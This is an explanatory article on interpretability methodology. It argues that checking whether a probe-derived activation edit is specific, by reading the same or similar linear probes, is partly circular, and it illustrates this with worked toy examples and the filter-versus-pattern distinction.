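# Circularity in using linear probes to verify the specificity of probe-derived edits

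## What is a probe-derived edit, and when is it specific?

A probe-derived edit is a change to a neural network's internal state, computed from a probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a concept from that state. Researchers make such edits to correct a network's mistakes, to steer what it writes, and to find out which concepts its decisions depend on. They usually want the edit to be specific, meaning that it changes one concept and leaves the others alone. They often check this by measuring whether the edit changes the outputs of probes for other concepts. This check is partly circular because the edit was itself computed from the same kind of probe, trained on the same internal states.

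### Activations and probes

A network f that maps an input x to an output can be split at a layer into two parts. The lower part, h, turns the input into a vector of numbers, often with hundreds or thousands of entries, and the upper part, g, turns that vector into the output, so f(x) = g(h(x)). The vector is called the activation at that layer, and for a fixed input it can be written as h. No entry is labeled as standing for a concept such as "dog" or "fracture".

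A linear probe is a classifier that uses the activation h to predict whether a concept is present. To train one, a researcher collects inputs labeled for the concept, runs them through the lower part of the network, and fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that the score w·h + b is positive when the concept is present and negative when it is absent. The probe's reading is either this score or the probability a logistic function computes from it. The activations with a score of zero form the probe's decision boundary, a flat surface perpendicular to w. The reading therefore rises fastest in the direction of w, which is why a probe can be used for editing.

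*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method to examine a network layer by layer, and found that a linear classifier separated the classes more easily in deeper layers. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviewed the large literature on probing in language research and the method's known weaknesses. One weakness that matters a lot for editing is that an accurate probe shows that the concept is predictable from the activation, but not that g uses it. The probe would be just as accurate if g ignored the direction w completely.

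### Why anyone edits a hidden layer

That weakness is a reason to edit activations. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door". BERT, a language model that fills in masked words, should prefer "locks" to "lock" because "boy" is singular. To test whether BERT uses the subject's number to make this choice, one can change the encoded number from singular to plural in the activation, run the layers above it, and see whether the preference flips. Researchers call this causal probing. The inference is valid only if the edit changed the subject's number and nothing else that affects the choice of verb.

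The other motive is more practical. In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) imagine a doctor who disagrees with a chest X-ray classifier about a finding such as edema (fluid in the lungs) and wants to correct that finding and see how the classifier's output changes. This is easy in a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a list of named concepts and then computes its output from that list alone, so the doctor can overwrite an entry. But most networks have no such concept layer, and training a network with one from the start requires concept labels throughout the training data.

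A concept layer can also be added to a network that has already been trained. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, train one linear classifier per concept, project the activations onto the resulting weight vectors, and fit a simple predictor on top. On a set of skin-lesion images, a layer of eight concepts nearly matched the original network, with an area under the ROC curve (AUROC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) of 0.947 against 0.963. On CIFAR100, a set of everyday images in a hundred classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0%, and adding a bypass around the concept layer raised it to 68.0%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues wanted to repair the model's behaviour across all inputs, whereas the doctor wants to correct one finding for one patient. If the network is left unchanged, the natural way to make that correction is to edit the activation.

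### Moving along the probe's direction

Every edit of this kind replaces h with some h′ and then computes g(h′). The simplest adds a multiple of the weight vector:

h′ = h + αw

Adding αw to an activation, where w is the probe's weight vector, raises the probe's score by α‖w‖², or lowers it if α is negative. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried this to make the language model LLaMA-7B more truthful. They trained a truthfulness probe on each attention head (a subunit of a layer), kept the heads with the most accurate probes, and shifted those heads' activations at every generated word. They note that a shift along the weight vector amounts to one gradient step towards a higher predicted probability of truth.

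They settled on a different vector, though, which runs from the average "false" activation to the average "true" one. It raised the model's combined score for truthful and informative answers from 30.5% to 42.3%, while the probe's weight vector raised it to 34.8%. Current steering work tends to use this difference of means. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) call it standard and use it to build steering directions for a taxonomy of 67 behaviours. Strictly speaking, such an edit does not come from a trained probe, but it is closely related to one that does, because a classifier that assigns each activation to the nearer class average has this difference as its weight vector.

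A researcher who wants to delete a concept can project the direction out:

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

Now w·h′ = 0, so the probe returns the score b for every input. One projection seldom removes the concept completely, because other directions usually encode it too. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) therefore train a new probe on the projected activations, project out its direction, and repeat until no new linear probe does better than guessing. The method is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP), after the nullspace of a probe, which is the set of vectors that its weights map to zero.

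AlterRep builds on INLP and sets the concept to a chosen value instead of deleting it. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, split the activation into a part h_N in the shared nullspace and one component along each of INLP's directions. They leave h_N alone, flip every component that has the wrong sign, and multiply all the components by a constant α. For a single direction, and for the value "absent", this gives

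h′ = h_N − α (|w·h| / ‖w‖²) w

With α = 1 the result is a mirror image of an activation on the "present" side. The paper's experiments use eight directions and α = 4, so each component ends up four times its original size. Its appendix proves that all eight classifiers then output the intended value, so no experiment is needed to confirm that the edit succeeds by its own probes.

A small example shows how closely related these edits are. Suppose the activation is h = (1, 3) and the probe has the unit weight vector w = (0.6, 0.8) and bias b = 0. The score is w·h + b = 0.6 + 2.4 = 3, so the probe classifies the concept as present.

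| Edit | Edited activation | New score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add αw with α = −5 | (−2, −1) | −2 |
| Project w out | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 |
| AlterRep towards "absent", α = 1 | (−2.6, −1.8) | −3 |
| AlterRep towards "absent", α = 4 | (−8, −9) | −12 |

All four edited activations lie on the line through h in the direction of w, so they share the perpendicular component (−0.8, 0.6) and differ only in their position along the line. The last one is far from h, and we cannot tell from the probe's score whether g behaves sensibly at that distance.

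These edits are still used. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) moves an image classifier's activations along a concept's direction, or projects out a set of concepts, and measures the change in the margin between two classes, such as beagle and English foxhound. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses AlterRep as a baseline on a LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters. Canby and colleagues include related nonlinear edits that follow the gradient of a small neural-network probe while staying within a fixed distance of the original activation.

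### The edit of Laguna and colleagues, step by step

In the methods described so far, the researcher picks α and handles one concept at a time. Laguna and colleagues use an optimiser to choose the distance, and they correct several concepts together.

The first step is to train a probe q on a small set of examples with concept labels. The probe outputs one value for each concept, and it is linear in the main experiments. The X-ray data have thirteen concepts, including edema, fracture, pneumonia and lung opacity.

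Next comes the edit. The user supplies a list c′ of the concept values that the activation should express. Ideally one would look for the closest activation whose readings equal c′ exactly. The paper relaxes this to a trade-off:

minimise over h′:  λ · L_c(q(h′), c′) + d(h, h′)

Here L_c is the probe's concept loss, which grows as the probe's readings move away from c′, and d is the distance from the old activation, Euclidean unless stated otherwise. Gradient descent starts at h. The weight λ, usually 0.8, sets the trade-off between matching c′ and staying close to the old activation. Because a mismatch is only penalised, the readings need not reach c′.

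With a linear probe, the best h′ is always h plus a linear combination of the concepts' weight vectors, because any movement perpendicular to all of them would add distance without reducing the loss. This extends the "add a multiple of w" edit to many weight vectors, with the optimiser setting the multiples.

Finally, the upper part computes g(h′), and the user sees the new output. In one illustration, the network misclassifies a grizzly bear as an otter. The user corrects a few concepts, such as "fierce", "timid" and "muscle", and the prediction changes to grizzly bear. The same procedure can also introduce an error, as in another illustration where an edit changes the prediction for a correctly classified grizzly bear to polar bear.

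Under the default strategy, described in the appendix, c′ starts as a copy of the probe's own predictions, and only the concepts the user selects for correction receive their true values. For every other concept, the loss therefore penalises any drift from the probe's original reading. If someone later checks specificity with the same probe and finds that the non-target readings barely moved, they have confirmed that the optimiser kept the loss low on those concepts.

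### What intervenability measures

To judge these edits Laguna and colleagues define a quantity called intervenability. Write y for the true output label and L_y for the loss on it. Intervenability is the average of

L_y(g(h), y) − L_y(g(h′), y)

over the data and over the choice of corrected concepts. It is the improvement in the final prediction that comes from supplying better concept values. (The paper calls y the "target", which has nothing to do with the target concept, the one an edit is meant to change.) In practice its graphs show how well the network predicts the label as the number of corrected concepts grows.

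Correcting concepts improved the predictions of ordinary, untuned networks on the animal images but not on the chest X-rays. The paper describes the untuned X-ray networks as not intervenable and suggests that they may not rely strongly on the listed findings. The findings were also harder to decode, with a linear probe reaching an average AUROC of 0.743, against 0.991 for the animal attributes. After the upper part g was fine-tuned for intervenability, the corrections did help, more than in a purpose-built concept bottleneck model. Because this fine-tuning trains g on edited activations, the gain shows that a network can learn to respond well to such edits, but it is much weaker evidence about what the original network was doing.

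The paper does not test whether non-target concepts survive an edit, either in the main text or in the appendices. Every performance figure it gives after an edit concerns the output label. It reports how well probes predict the concepts, but only on unedited activations. For that purpose it fits a separate logistic regression, which is not used to compute the edits. This regression is close to what a test for side effects would need, but the paper never applies it to edited activations.

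The closest the paper comes to such a test is a plot of activations from synthetic data, before and after editing, along their two directions of greatest variation. At λ = 0.2, the edited activations mostly stay among the originals. At λ = 0.4, many fall visibly outside them. The paper advises tuning λ if edited activations should remain plausible, but most of its other experiments use λ = 0.8.

Laguna and colleagues wanted to improve label predictions, so it was reasonable to measure those predictions. But a side effect that improved them would also raise the intervenability score, so a high score is not evidence that the edit is specific.

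### What "specific" can mean

Suppose the doctor corrects edema from present to absent, and someone reports that the edit was specific. They might mean that the probes for other findings, such as fracture and pneumonia, give the same readings as before. They might mean that everything else in the activation is unchanged, including things nobody has trained a probe for. Or they might mean that the network behaves the same except where edema should make a difference. People use "specific" for all three claims, though one can be true when another is false.

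All of them must allow for some changes to other concepts, because concepts can be related. Edema appears on a radiograph as opacity in the lungs, and lung opacity is also on the list of concepts. If edema was the only cause of the opacity, then correcting edema to "absent" while holding lung opacity at "present" is medically inconsistent. Specificity rules out only unwarranted changes, and someone has to decide beforehand which those are.

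Causal probing usually tests whether an edit leaves probe readings for non-target concepts unchanged, which is the easiest specificity claim to test. Canby and colleagues define an edit's "selectivity" by how little it changes the predictions for those concepts, using probes trained separately from the ones that made the edit. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* scores its edits in the same way. The claim covers only labelled concepts, and for each one, a linear probe detects only movement along its own weight vector.

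**Information.** Ravfogel and colleagues make a much larger claim for AlterRep, that it alters one feature while "leaving intact all other aspects of the original representation", though they concede in a footnote that the method approximates this ideal. Linear readings cannot establish this claim, because they can miss most of what an activation carries about a concept. In the original INLP experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors to remove gender. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. They expected this, since INLP is designed only to defeat linear classifiers. Gender was the target concept there, but a linear reading can miss information about a non-target concept in the same way, so a steady reading for fracture does not show that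 the information about fracture is undisturbed.

An edit can also change probe readings without removing any information. Adding the same vector αw to every activation shifts the reading of every probe whose weight vector is not perpendicular to w, but anyone who knows αw can subtract it again. Projection does lose information, because it removes the component along w. AlterRep with one direction loses less, because it discards the sign of that component but keeps its size.

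Researchers who care about the rest of the activation have mostly measured its geometry instead. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compares 35 rounds of INLP with a single well-chosen projection, and finds that the projection hides gender from linear classifiers about as well while changing fewer of the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words. This is a good argument for the single projection, but it only concerns distances between word vectors, and a network's later layers may be far more sensitive to some distances than to others.

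**Behaviour.** Testing this claim requires running the upper layers of the network on the edited activation and examining the output. Ravfogel and colleagues did this for AlterRep. In "The skater the officers love [MASK] happy", the verb should agree with "skater", which lies outside the relative clause "the officers love". They edited BERT's activation to encode, wrongly, that the verb was inside the clause, and the probability of choosing the wrong verb form rose by up to 14 percentage points. They then applied the edit to sentences where the clause boundary should make no difference, either because both nouns had the same number or because there was no relative clause. Error rates there did not change significantly. Edits along random directions did not produce this pattern. This is decent evidence that the edit affects behaviour specifically, but only for the choice between "is" and "are".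 It does not establish that the edit leaves all other aspects of the representation unchanged. Other steering edits may also be less specific. When Ong and colleagues scored text written by steered models, between 33% and 50% of the behaviour pairs they tested showed a significant side effect.

The claim one needs depends on the purpose of the edit. The doctor needs the claim about behaviour, because a disturbance in the activation that never reaches the output does no harm to the patient. The researcher asking whether BERT uses grammatical number needs something closer to the claim about information, because if the edit also disturbed another feature that g relies on, the verb might have flipped for that reason. Probe readings matter to them only as a proxy, and they are a popular one because they take almost no effort to compute once the probes exist.

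## Why can an edit's own probes not vouch for it?

Anyone who has the probes' weight vectors can compute the outcome of the usual specificity check without running the edited network. Take the additive edit h′ = h + αu, where u is any direction, and a non-target probe j with weight vector w_j and offset b_j. After the edit, its score is

w_j·h′ + b_j = (w_j·h + b_j) + α w_j·u

The edit therefore shifts the score by α w_j·u. This shift does not depend on the activation h, so it is the same for every input. It also does not depend on g, the upper part of the network. Suppose u and w_j both have length 1, their cosine similarity is 0.1, and α = 2. An edit to edema then raises the fracture score by 0.2 on every X-ray. If researchers report probabilities instead of scores, the change varies between X-rays, but only because the logistic function is steeper near the decision boundary.

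Projection works out almost the same way. Substituting h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w into the score of probe j gives a shift of

− (w·h)(w_j·w) / ‖w‖²

The shift depends on the input only through w·h, which is the target probe's score minus its offset. If w_j is perpendicular to w, the shift is zero for every input. Edits that use several probes add more terms of the same kind. With a linear probe, Laguna and colleagues' edit adds a multiple a_i of each concept's weight vector w_i, so the reading for concept j moves by the sum of a_i (w_j·w_i). The optimiser sets those multiples without using g.

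One way to see what this means is to imagine replacing g. Give the upper layers random weights, or make them return "healthy" for every patient, and the probe readings after the edit stay the same to the last decimal. (There is an exception for language models that write text under an edit: the changed words come back as input, so g does influence the activations at later words. On a fixed text the exception disappears.)

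In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic probe for each of the "Big Five" personality traits and steered the language model Llama-3-8B by adding the probes' weight vectors, scaled to length 1. They trained each new probe partly on activations that the earlier edits had already shifted. They present a matrix of cosines between the five vectors. These cosines are much smaller than those between independently trained probes, and they take this as a sign that users can control the traits independently. But for unit vectors at a single layer, each cosine is the shift that one edit causes in another probe's score, per unit of α, so the matrix is the circular check done for all pairs at once.

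Hoppe and colleagues do not base their argument on it, though. They also had GPT-4 score the steered model's answers to a 44-item personality questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5, and those scores depend on g. As intended, extraversion rose from 3.50 to 4.20, neuroticism rose from 2.88 to 4.1, and agreeableness fell from 4.00 to 2.62.

### Making the reading clean by construction

Although the result can be computed in advance, the plain additive edit still fails the check if w_j·u is large. But if researchers also use the non-target probes to design the edit, it can no longer fail the check.

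With one non-target probe, they subtract from u its component along w_j:

u′ = u − (w_j·u / ‖w_j‖²) w_j

Now w_j·u′ = 0. For several non-target probes, let W be the matrix whose rows are their weight vectors, and assume that no row is a combination of the others. Then

u′ = u − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹Wu

satisfies Wu′ = 0, and none of the non-target readings moves on any input, however large α is. Someone who then reports that the non-target readings stayed put has confirmed that the subtraction worked. The condition also leaves a lot of room. In an activation with 768 entries, twelve non-target probes rule out twelve directions and leave 756 in which an edit can move as far as it likes without changing any of their readings.

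Including the non-target readings in the edit's loss, as Laguna and colleagues do by default, has a weaker version of the same effect. The readings may drift a little, and how much depends mostly on λ.

The target reading can be circular too. *RAPTOR* (2026) chooses the strength of the edit at each layer so that the probe's probability for the target concept reaches about 0.9999. A logistic probe gives that probability at a score of 9.21, so an edit along w needs α = (9.21 − s) / ‖w‖², where s is the score before the edit. The paper then counts an edit as successful if the final probability is at least 0.9999. Choosing the strength this way almost guarantees the nearly perfect success rate it reports. *RAPTOR* acknowledges that success by this measure does not guarantee good output, and adds a blinded evaluation in which a language model judges the generated text.

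In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) directly tested what happens to behaviour when the overlap is made exactly zero, although they ran the test for a different reason. They trained the language model Qwen3.5-9B on documents about fictitious characters, each with two unrelated traits. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages human friendships. When they steered the trained model towards only the first trait, using a difference of mean activations, the second trait also appeared, in up to 70% of responses for Ducky.

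To test whether overlap between the two directions explained the side effect, Hahm and colleagues extracted a direction for the second trait and subtracted the steering vector's projection onto it. This is the formula for u′ above, with a difference of means in place of w_j. The second trait still appeared in up to 60% of Ducky's responses, and in up to 70% and 80% for the other two characters. These are the highest rates across a sweep of layers and strengths, so they show that the side effect can survive the subtraction, but not how large it typically is. A reading along the subtracted direction would not have changed, even when the second trait appeared.

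Orthogonalising can also weaken steering. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), the directions for extraversion and openness had a cosine of 0.682, and those for agreeableness and neuroticism had a cosine of −0.554. Forcing all the trait directions to be orthogonal removed the overlap but substantially weakened the steering. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) recommends the technique for steering several traits together, but acknowledges that interference remains.

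### Two copies of one concept

A network with three hidden coordinates is enough to show how the check goes wrong in both directions. Let t be the target concept and c a non-target concept, each +1 when present and −1 when absent, and let the activation be

h = (t, c, c)

Coordinates 2 and 3 hold identical copies of c. The upper part of the network takes c from coordinate 2 and ignores coordinate 3. The non-target probe has weights (0, 0, 1), so it reads only coordinate 3, and its output is exactly c on every unedited input.

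A target probe with weights (2, 1, 0) has the score 2t + c, which is 3, 1, −1 or −3. The sign always matches t, so this probe is also perfectly accurate, despite the stray weight on coordinate 2. Using its weight vector as the edit, with α = 1, moves t from −1 to +1. The non-target reading stays the same because coordinate 3 has not moved. But the edit also shifts the value of c that the network uses by 1, which is half the distance from absent to present.

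A target probe with weights (2, 0, 1) is just as accurate, but its edit has the opposite result. The non-target probe's reading changes by 1, while the network's own value of c stays the same. A researcher who trusted the non-target probe would approve the harmful edit and reject the harmless one.

Accuracy on unedited inputs can't show which non-target probe is better. A probe that gives each copy a weight of one half also returns exactly c on every unedited input. So does any probe with weights (0, a, 1 − a), for any number a, because ac + (1 − a)c = c. The table shows how far the non-target reading moves under three edits.

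| What is measured | Value on unedited inputs | Shift from edit (2, 1, 0) | Shift from edit (2, 0, 1) | Shift from edit (2, 1, −1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe (0, 0, 1) | c | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Probe (0, ½, ½) | c | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Probe (0, 1, 0) | c | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The network's own use of c | c | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The probe that averages the copies gives the same shift for the harmful edit (2, 1, 0) and the harmless edit (2, 0, 1), and it misses the edit (2, 1, −1) completely. Only the probe (0, 1, 0) always matches the network, but held-out accuracy cannot distinguish it from the others because all these probes are perfect on held-out data. Every unedited activation lies on the plane where coordinates 2 and 3 are equal, so the training data do not constrain how a probe responds to a difference between the copies, and an edit can create such a difference. Real networks seldom contain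 exact copies, but they often encode a concept along several directions.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) contains a precedent for the example, though it questions a different inference, from a successful edit to the place where a network stores a variable. Its toy network turns a number x into the hidden activation (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, which equals x. The first coordinate has no connection to the output, and the second is zero on every real input, so only the third affects the output on real inputs. Suppose we replace the activation's component along (1, 1, 0) with the one from a run on another number x′. The output becomes x′, the same result as replacing the third coordinate with x′. This edit also moves the activation outside the set that the network normally produces, and changes a coordinate that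 affects the output but never varies in the data.

### What "the same probe" can mean

The probe that makes an edit and the probe that judges it can have several things in common, and a researcher can remove some of these overlaps while leaving others in place. People who object to this kind of check often say only that it uses the same probe twice.

The probe that shapes an edit and the probe that checks it can share weights, as when the multi-concept probe of Laguna and colleagues does both. If a second, separately trained probe does the checking, the edit no longer holds the readings fixed by construction. But if the two training runs arrive at nearly the same weight vector, the second probe's readings will be nearly as steady as the first's.

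The probe used to make an edit and the probe used to check it can share training examples, in which case a sampling error that skews one will skew the other in the same way. Training them on separate examples prevents them from sharing these errors.

Correlated labels are more troublesome. If edema and lung opacity usually occur together in the data, a probe for either one can gain accuracy by relying on features of the other, and new patients from the same hospital will show the same correlation. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* reports this problem with warmth and sycophancy. Even after the two directions were orthogonalised, a plot of the training texts had almost nothing in the region for "warm but not sycophantic", although each text was meant to capture only one of the traits. Canby and colleagues avoid this problem in their validation probes by discarding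 sentences until the target and non-target labels are independent.

The result also depends on the probe family, including its regularisation, the penalty that training places on large weights. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) derives a range of directions from one labelled dataset by changing a single regularisation parameter. The range runs from the direction that separates the two classes best to the difference between the class means. Two laboratories with identical data can therefore have probes that point in different directions and give different values of α w_j·u. In the three-coordinate example, the regularisation does not depend on which copy the network uses. The common penalty on squared weights selects (0, ½, ½), while a penalty on absolute weights is the same for all probes (0, a, 1 − a) with a between 0 and 1.

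Finally, the edit and the validation probe can share a layer. The changes above all give a different w_j, but the shift is still α w_j·u and g is still absent. If the validation probe is at a later layer, the layers in between process the edited activation before the probe reads it. Ong and colleagues, for example, trained their probes four or five layers above the point where they injected the steering vector. If the edited network is actually run, this check includes part of g, but it doesn't test anything above the probe. The gain is limited in a transformer because each layer adds its output to a running sum, so the original αu is still part of the activation several layers later.

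Canby and colleagues separate the weights, the examples and the correlated labels, and they try both linear and nonlinear validation probes. However, these probes read the edited layer.

### Double dipping, and why fresh data do not cure this

In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) describe a related mistake called "double dipping", which is using one dataset both to select what to analyse and to analyse it. They found at least one such analysis in 57 (42%) of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008, and could not tell for another 20.

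To show the damage, they used all the data to select points in brain scans (voxels) that responded differently to different experimental conditions. They then split the data into training and test halves and trained a classifier to tell from the brain activity which task a person was doing and what kind of object the person saw. Accuracy was above 90% for both, but random numbers put through the same procedure gave equivalent results. When they used independent data to select the voxels, accuracy on random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, it fell to chance for the task and to about 75% for the kind of object, so only the object result was genuine.

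Fresh data fix double dipping because the bias comes from noise. Some voxels appear to respond to the task by chance, the selection step picks them, and the same chance pattern is still present when the classifier is applied to the same data. New measurements contain new noise, which does not systematically favour the selected voxels.

The shift α w_j·u does not depend on the activation, so evaluating it on new activations always gives the same number. Retraining the non-target probe on new labelled examples helps a little, because part of any w_j reflects the particular sample it was trained on, and a new sample replaces that part. But even an infinite sample, which would remove this effect, would only yield the best classifier for unedited activations. In the three-coordinate example, infinitely many classifiers tie for best, and more data from the plane where the copies agree cannot determine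 how to classify activations where they disagree.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues also describe a completely circular analysis, in which the assumptions determine the result whatever the data. Checking an orthogonalised edit with the probes used to orthogonalise it is circular in the same way, because the result does not depend on the network. They also warn against trusting orthogonality in their own field. Choosing voxels by their summed response to conditions A and B can bias a later test of the difference between A and B, even though the two contrasts are orthogonal. If there is more data for A than for B, the selection favours voxels with upward noise in B.

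A case closer to the probes comes from distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction in a language model's activations by running the edited model and rewarding the desired output. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) ask why copying activations along a DAS direction from one run into another often changes the output more than copying the whole activation does. On one task with Llama-3.2-3B, the learned direction had a larger effect than the whole activation on all 100 test pairs, so using held-out data did not remove the excess. The original training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. Replacing it with one that aims to match the effect of the whole activation removed most of the excess, both on this task and across fourteen models. Testing on new data does not remove a bias that comes from the training objective.

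*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) describes a form of circularity that is closer to ours than double dipping is. Researchers present something that already follows from existing knowledge as a new discovery, and Rubinov estimates that this has affected more than three thousand studies of brain networks in a decade. Rubinov's remedy is to build the existing knowledge into a benchmark model and test what the new result adds to it. For probe readings at the edited layer, the benchmark is α w_j·u, and the readings add nothing to it.

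### The argument, premise by premise

Written out, the case against the check has five premises.

1. The researcher computes the edited activation h′ from h and the probes.
2. The non-target readings after the edit follow from h′ and the probes.
3. Training fits the probes to activations and labels, without running g on an edited activation.
4. Whether an edit affects behaviour specifically depends on g(h′).
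5. Two networks can have the same lower part h and different upper parts, such that the same edit is specific in one and not in the other.

The first three premises imply that the readings are the same in both networks, while the last two imply that the right answer about the edit's specificity differs. The readings alone therefore cannot establish that an edit has a specific effect on behaviour. To prove the fifth premise, we can take the same h as in the three-coordinate example, let one network use copy 2 and the other use copy 3, and apply the edit (2, 1, 0). The argument also covers nonlinear probes, since none of the premises depends on linearity.

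A defender should challenge premise 3. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain the underlying distinction well: probes are fitted to the network's states, while DAS is fitted to the effect of an intervention. But gradient descent trained h and g together, and h presumably arranges its activations in ways that g can use. If networks represent each concept along one direction, and g uses that same direction to detect the concept, then perpendicular probes would suggest separate effects. *PERSONA* (2026) relies on a similar assumption when it verifies that its steering vectors represent independent dimensions of personality by checking how close they are to orthogonal.

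The belief may hold for some concepts in some networks, but it is a claim about g that the check assumes without testing. It also has counterexamples besides the one from Hahm and colleagues. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered a model along five behavioural traits, including autonomy, persistence and deference. The largest cosine between any two steering vectors was 0.086, yet steering one trait changed others, and the paper concludes that several distinct edits lead to the same change in behaviour.

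Geometry can support a specificity claim when the calculation includes g. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) studies the final step of a language model, the softmax function that turns an activation into probabilities, which is simple enough to include in a proof. The paper proves that, given a suitable linear probe and a distribution that factorises into the target concept and everything else, one particular edit changes the target while disturbing the rest as little as possible. This guarantee applies to the output, but it depends on those assumptions and on how "the rest" is defined. No comparable proof is available for an edit followed by twenty more layers.

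### What the check is good for

The check is still a good test of the code. A researcher can compute α w_j·u by hand and compare it with the shift measured in the running program. If the two differ by more than rounding error, something is wrong. The program may be editing a different layer from the one the probe reads, rescaling u without warning, or using the wrong sign. Mistakes like these are common, and they would ruin a behavioural experiment in ways that are much harder to diagnose.

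Comparing the probe directions also reveals overlap, using only one multiplication per coordinate. The extraversion and openness directions have a cosine of 0.682, so nobody should expect them to give independent control. The overlap might come from the network, correlated labels or the traits themselves, and all three are worth knowing about before spending money on generating text.

A bad probe reading can also be a real warning of side effects. Ong and colleagues tested a forecast very close to α w_j·u. They took the dot product of each steering direction with each behaviour's probe and compared the resulting ranking with the side effects that a language-model judge found in steered text. The rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, was between 0.22 and 0.34 across three models. That is above zero but weak, given that two halves of the measured side effects agreed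 with each other at 0.79 or better. Training the probes took at most about 2,000 ordinary generations per model, while measuring the side effects took about 128,000 steered ones.

If a large shift in the probes' readings is evidence that an edit is unspecific, a small shift must be some evidence that it is specific. The strength of that evidence depends on how often specific edits produce small shifts relative to unspecific ones. For an unadjusted edit, this ratio may be somewhat above 1. Once the researcher has orthogonalised the edit against the probes, the shifts are zero whether or not the edit is specific, so the ratio is exactly 1 and the readings are no evidence either way. Choosing the edit with the smallest shifts from fifty candidates also weakens the evidence, though less completely. Researchers who want the warning should therefore record the shifts before they adjust anything.

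## How can the probes see no side effect when the output changes?

A false all-clear occurs when an edit changes how the network uses a non-target concept without changing that concept's probe reading. The three-coordinate example required two identical copies of a concept for this to happen. In ordinary activations it can happen without copies, because the weights that best detect a concept usually point in a different direction from the one in which the concept shifts the activations.

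### Filters and patterns

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain the distinction with a recording from two sensors. Sensor 1 picks up a brain signal s together with a strong distractor d, such as the heartbeat. Sensor 2 picks up only the distractor:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Subtracting the second recording from the first recovers s exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). Sensor 2 gets a weight of the same size as sensor 1, although it records none of the signal. Haufe and colleagues call such a weight vector a filter, and they call the vector of the signal's strength at each sensor a pattern. Here the pattern is (1, 0).

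A linear probe is a filter, so its weights include whatever subtractions help isolate the concept, whereas the pattern describes how the activation differs when the concept is present. If an edit raises both recordings by 1, the filter's output stays the same, because the edit looks exactly like a stronger heartbeat. But anything downstream that uses sensor 1 directly gets a value 1 higher.

The same thing can happen with two coordinates of an activation. Suppose a non-target concept c shifts the average of coordinate 1 by 1 and leaves coordinate 2 alone, so the difference between the class means is Δμ = (1, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1, and the covariance between them is 0.8:

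Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

If the classes are Gaussian, the best linear classifier is the Fisher discriminant, which multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance:

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ = (1, −0.8) / 0.36

The negative weight on coordinate 2 subtracts an estimate of the background in coordinate 1. This raises the probe's AUROC to 0.88, from 0.76 for coordinate 1 alone.

Editing the activation along u = (0.8, 1) leaves the reading for c unchanged on every input, at any strength, because w·u is proportional to 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. But adding u once moves coordinate 1, the only one whose average depends on c, by 0.8, which is 80% of the distance between the class means.

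A direction like this can arise without anyone searching for it. In the example, coordinate 1 rises by 0.8 on average when coordinate 2 rises by 1. If a target concept changes coordinate 2, and coordinate 1 changes with it in that proportion, the concept's difference of means points along (0.8, 1), which is the variation that the probe for c cancels.

A more accurate probe would not help, because the more accurate probe here is the one that misses the shift. The weaker probe, which uses coordinate 1 alone, would have detected it. Researchers who choose the settings of their validation probes by accuracy, as Canby and colleagues do, would pick the more accurate probe and miss the shift.

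Haufe and colleagues also show how to recover the pattern from the filter. For a single concept, they multiply w by the covariance of the activations over the whole dataset. If both classes are equally common in the example, that covariance is [[1.25, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]. Multiplying it by (1, −0.8) gives (0.61, 0), which points in the same direction as the true pattern (1, 0).

The weights can be even more misleading than they are here. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the second channel has almost no correlation with the class label (0.04), but the best classifier gives it twice the weight of the first. Including the second channel raises the classifier's correlation with the label from 0.83 to 0.92.

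Researchers have also applied the distinction to image classifiers. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) points out that concept vectors taken from classifier weights depend on distractors in the training data. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) gives each concept two vectors, an encoding direction that carries the information and a decoding direction that extracts it.

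None of this proves that the output changes. A defender of the probes can reply that training also shaped the upper layers g, which benefit from cancelling background variation too. If g extracts c with the weights (1, −0.8), then the edit along (0.8, 1) is harmless and the steady reading is correct. So whether the edit is harmless in practice depends on whether real networks respond to the filter or to the pattern.

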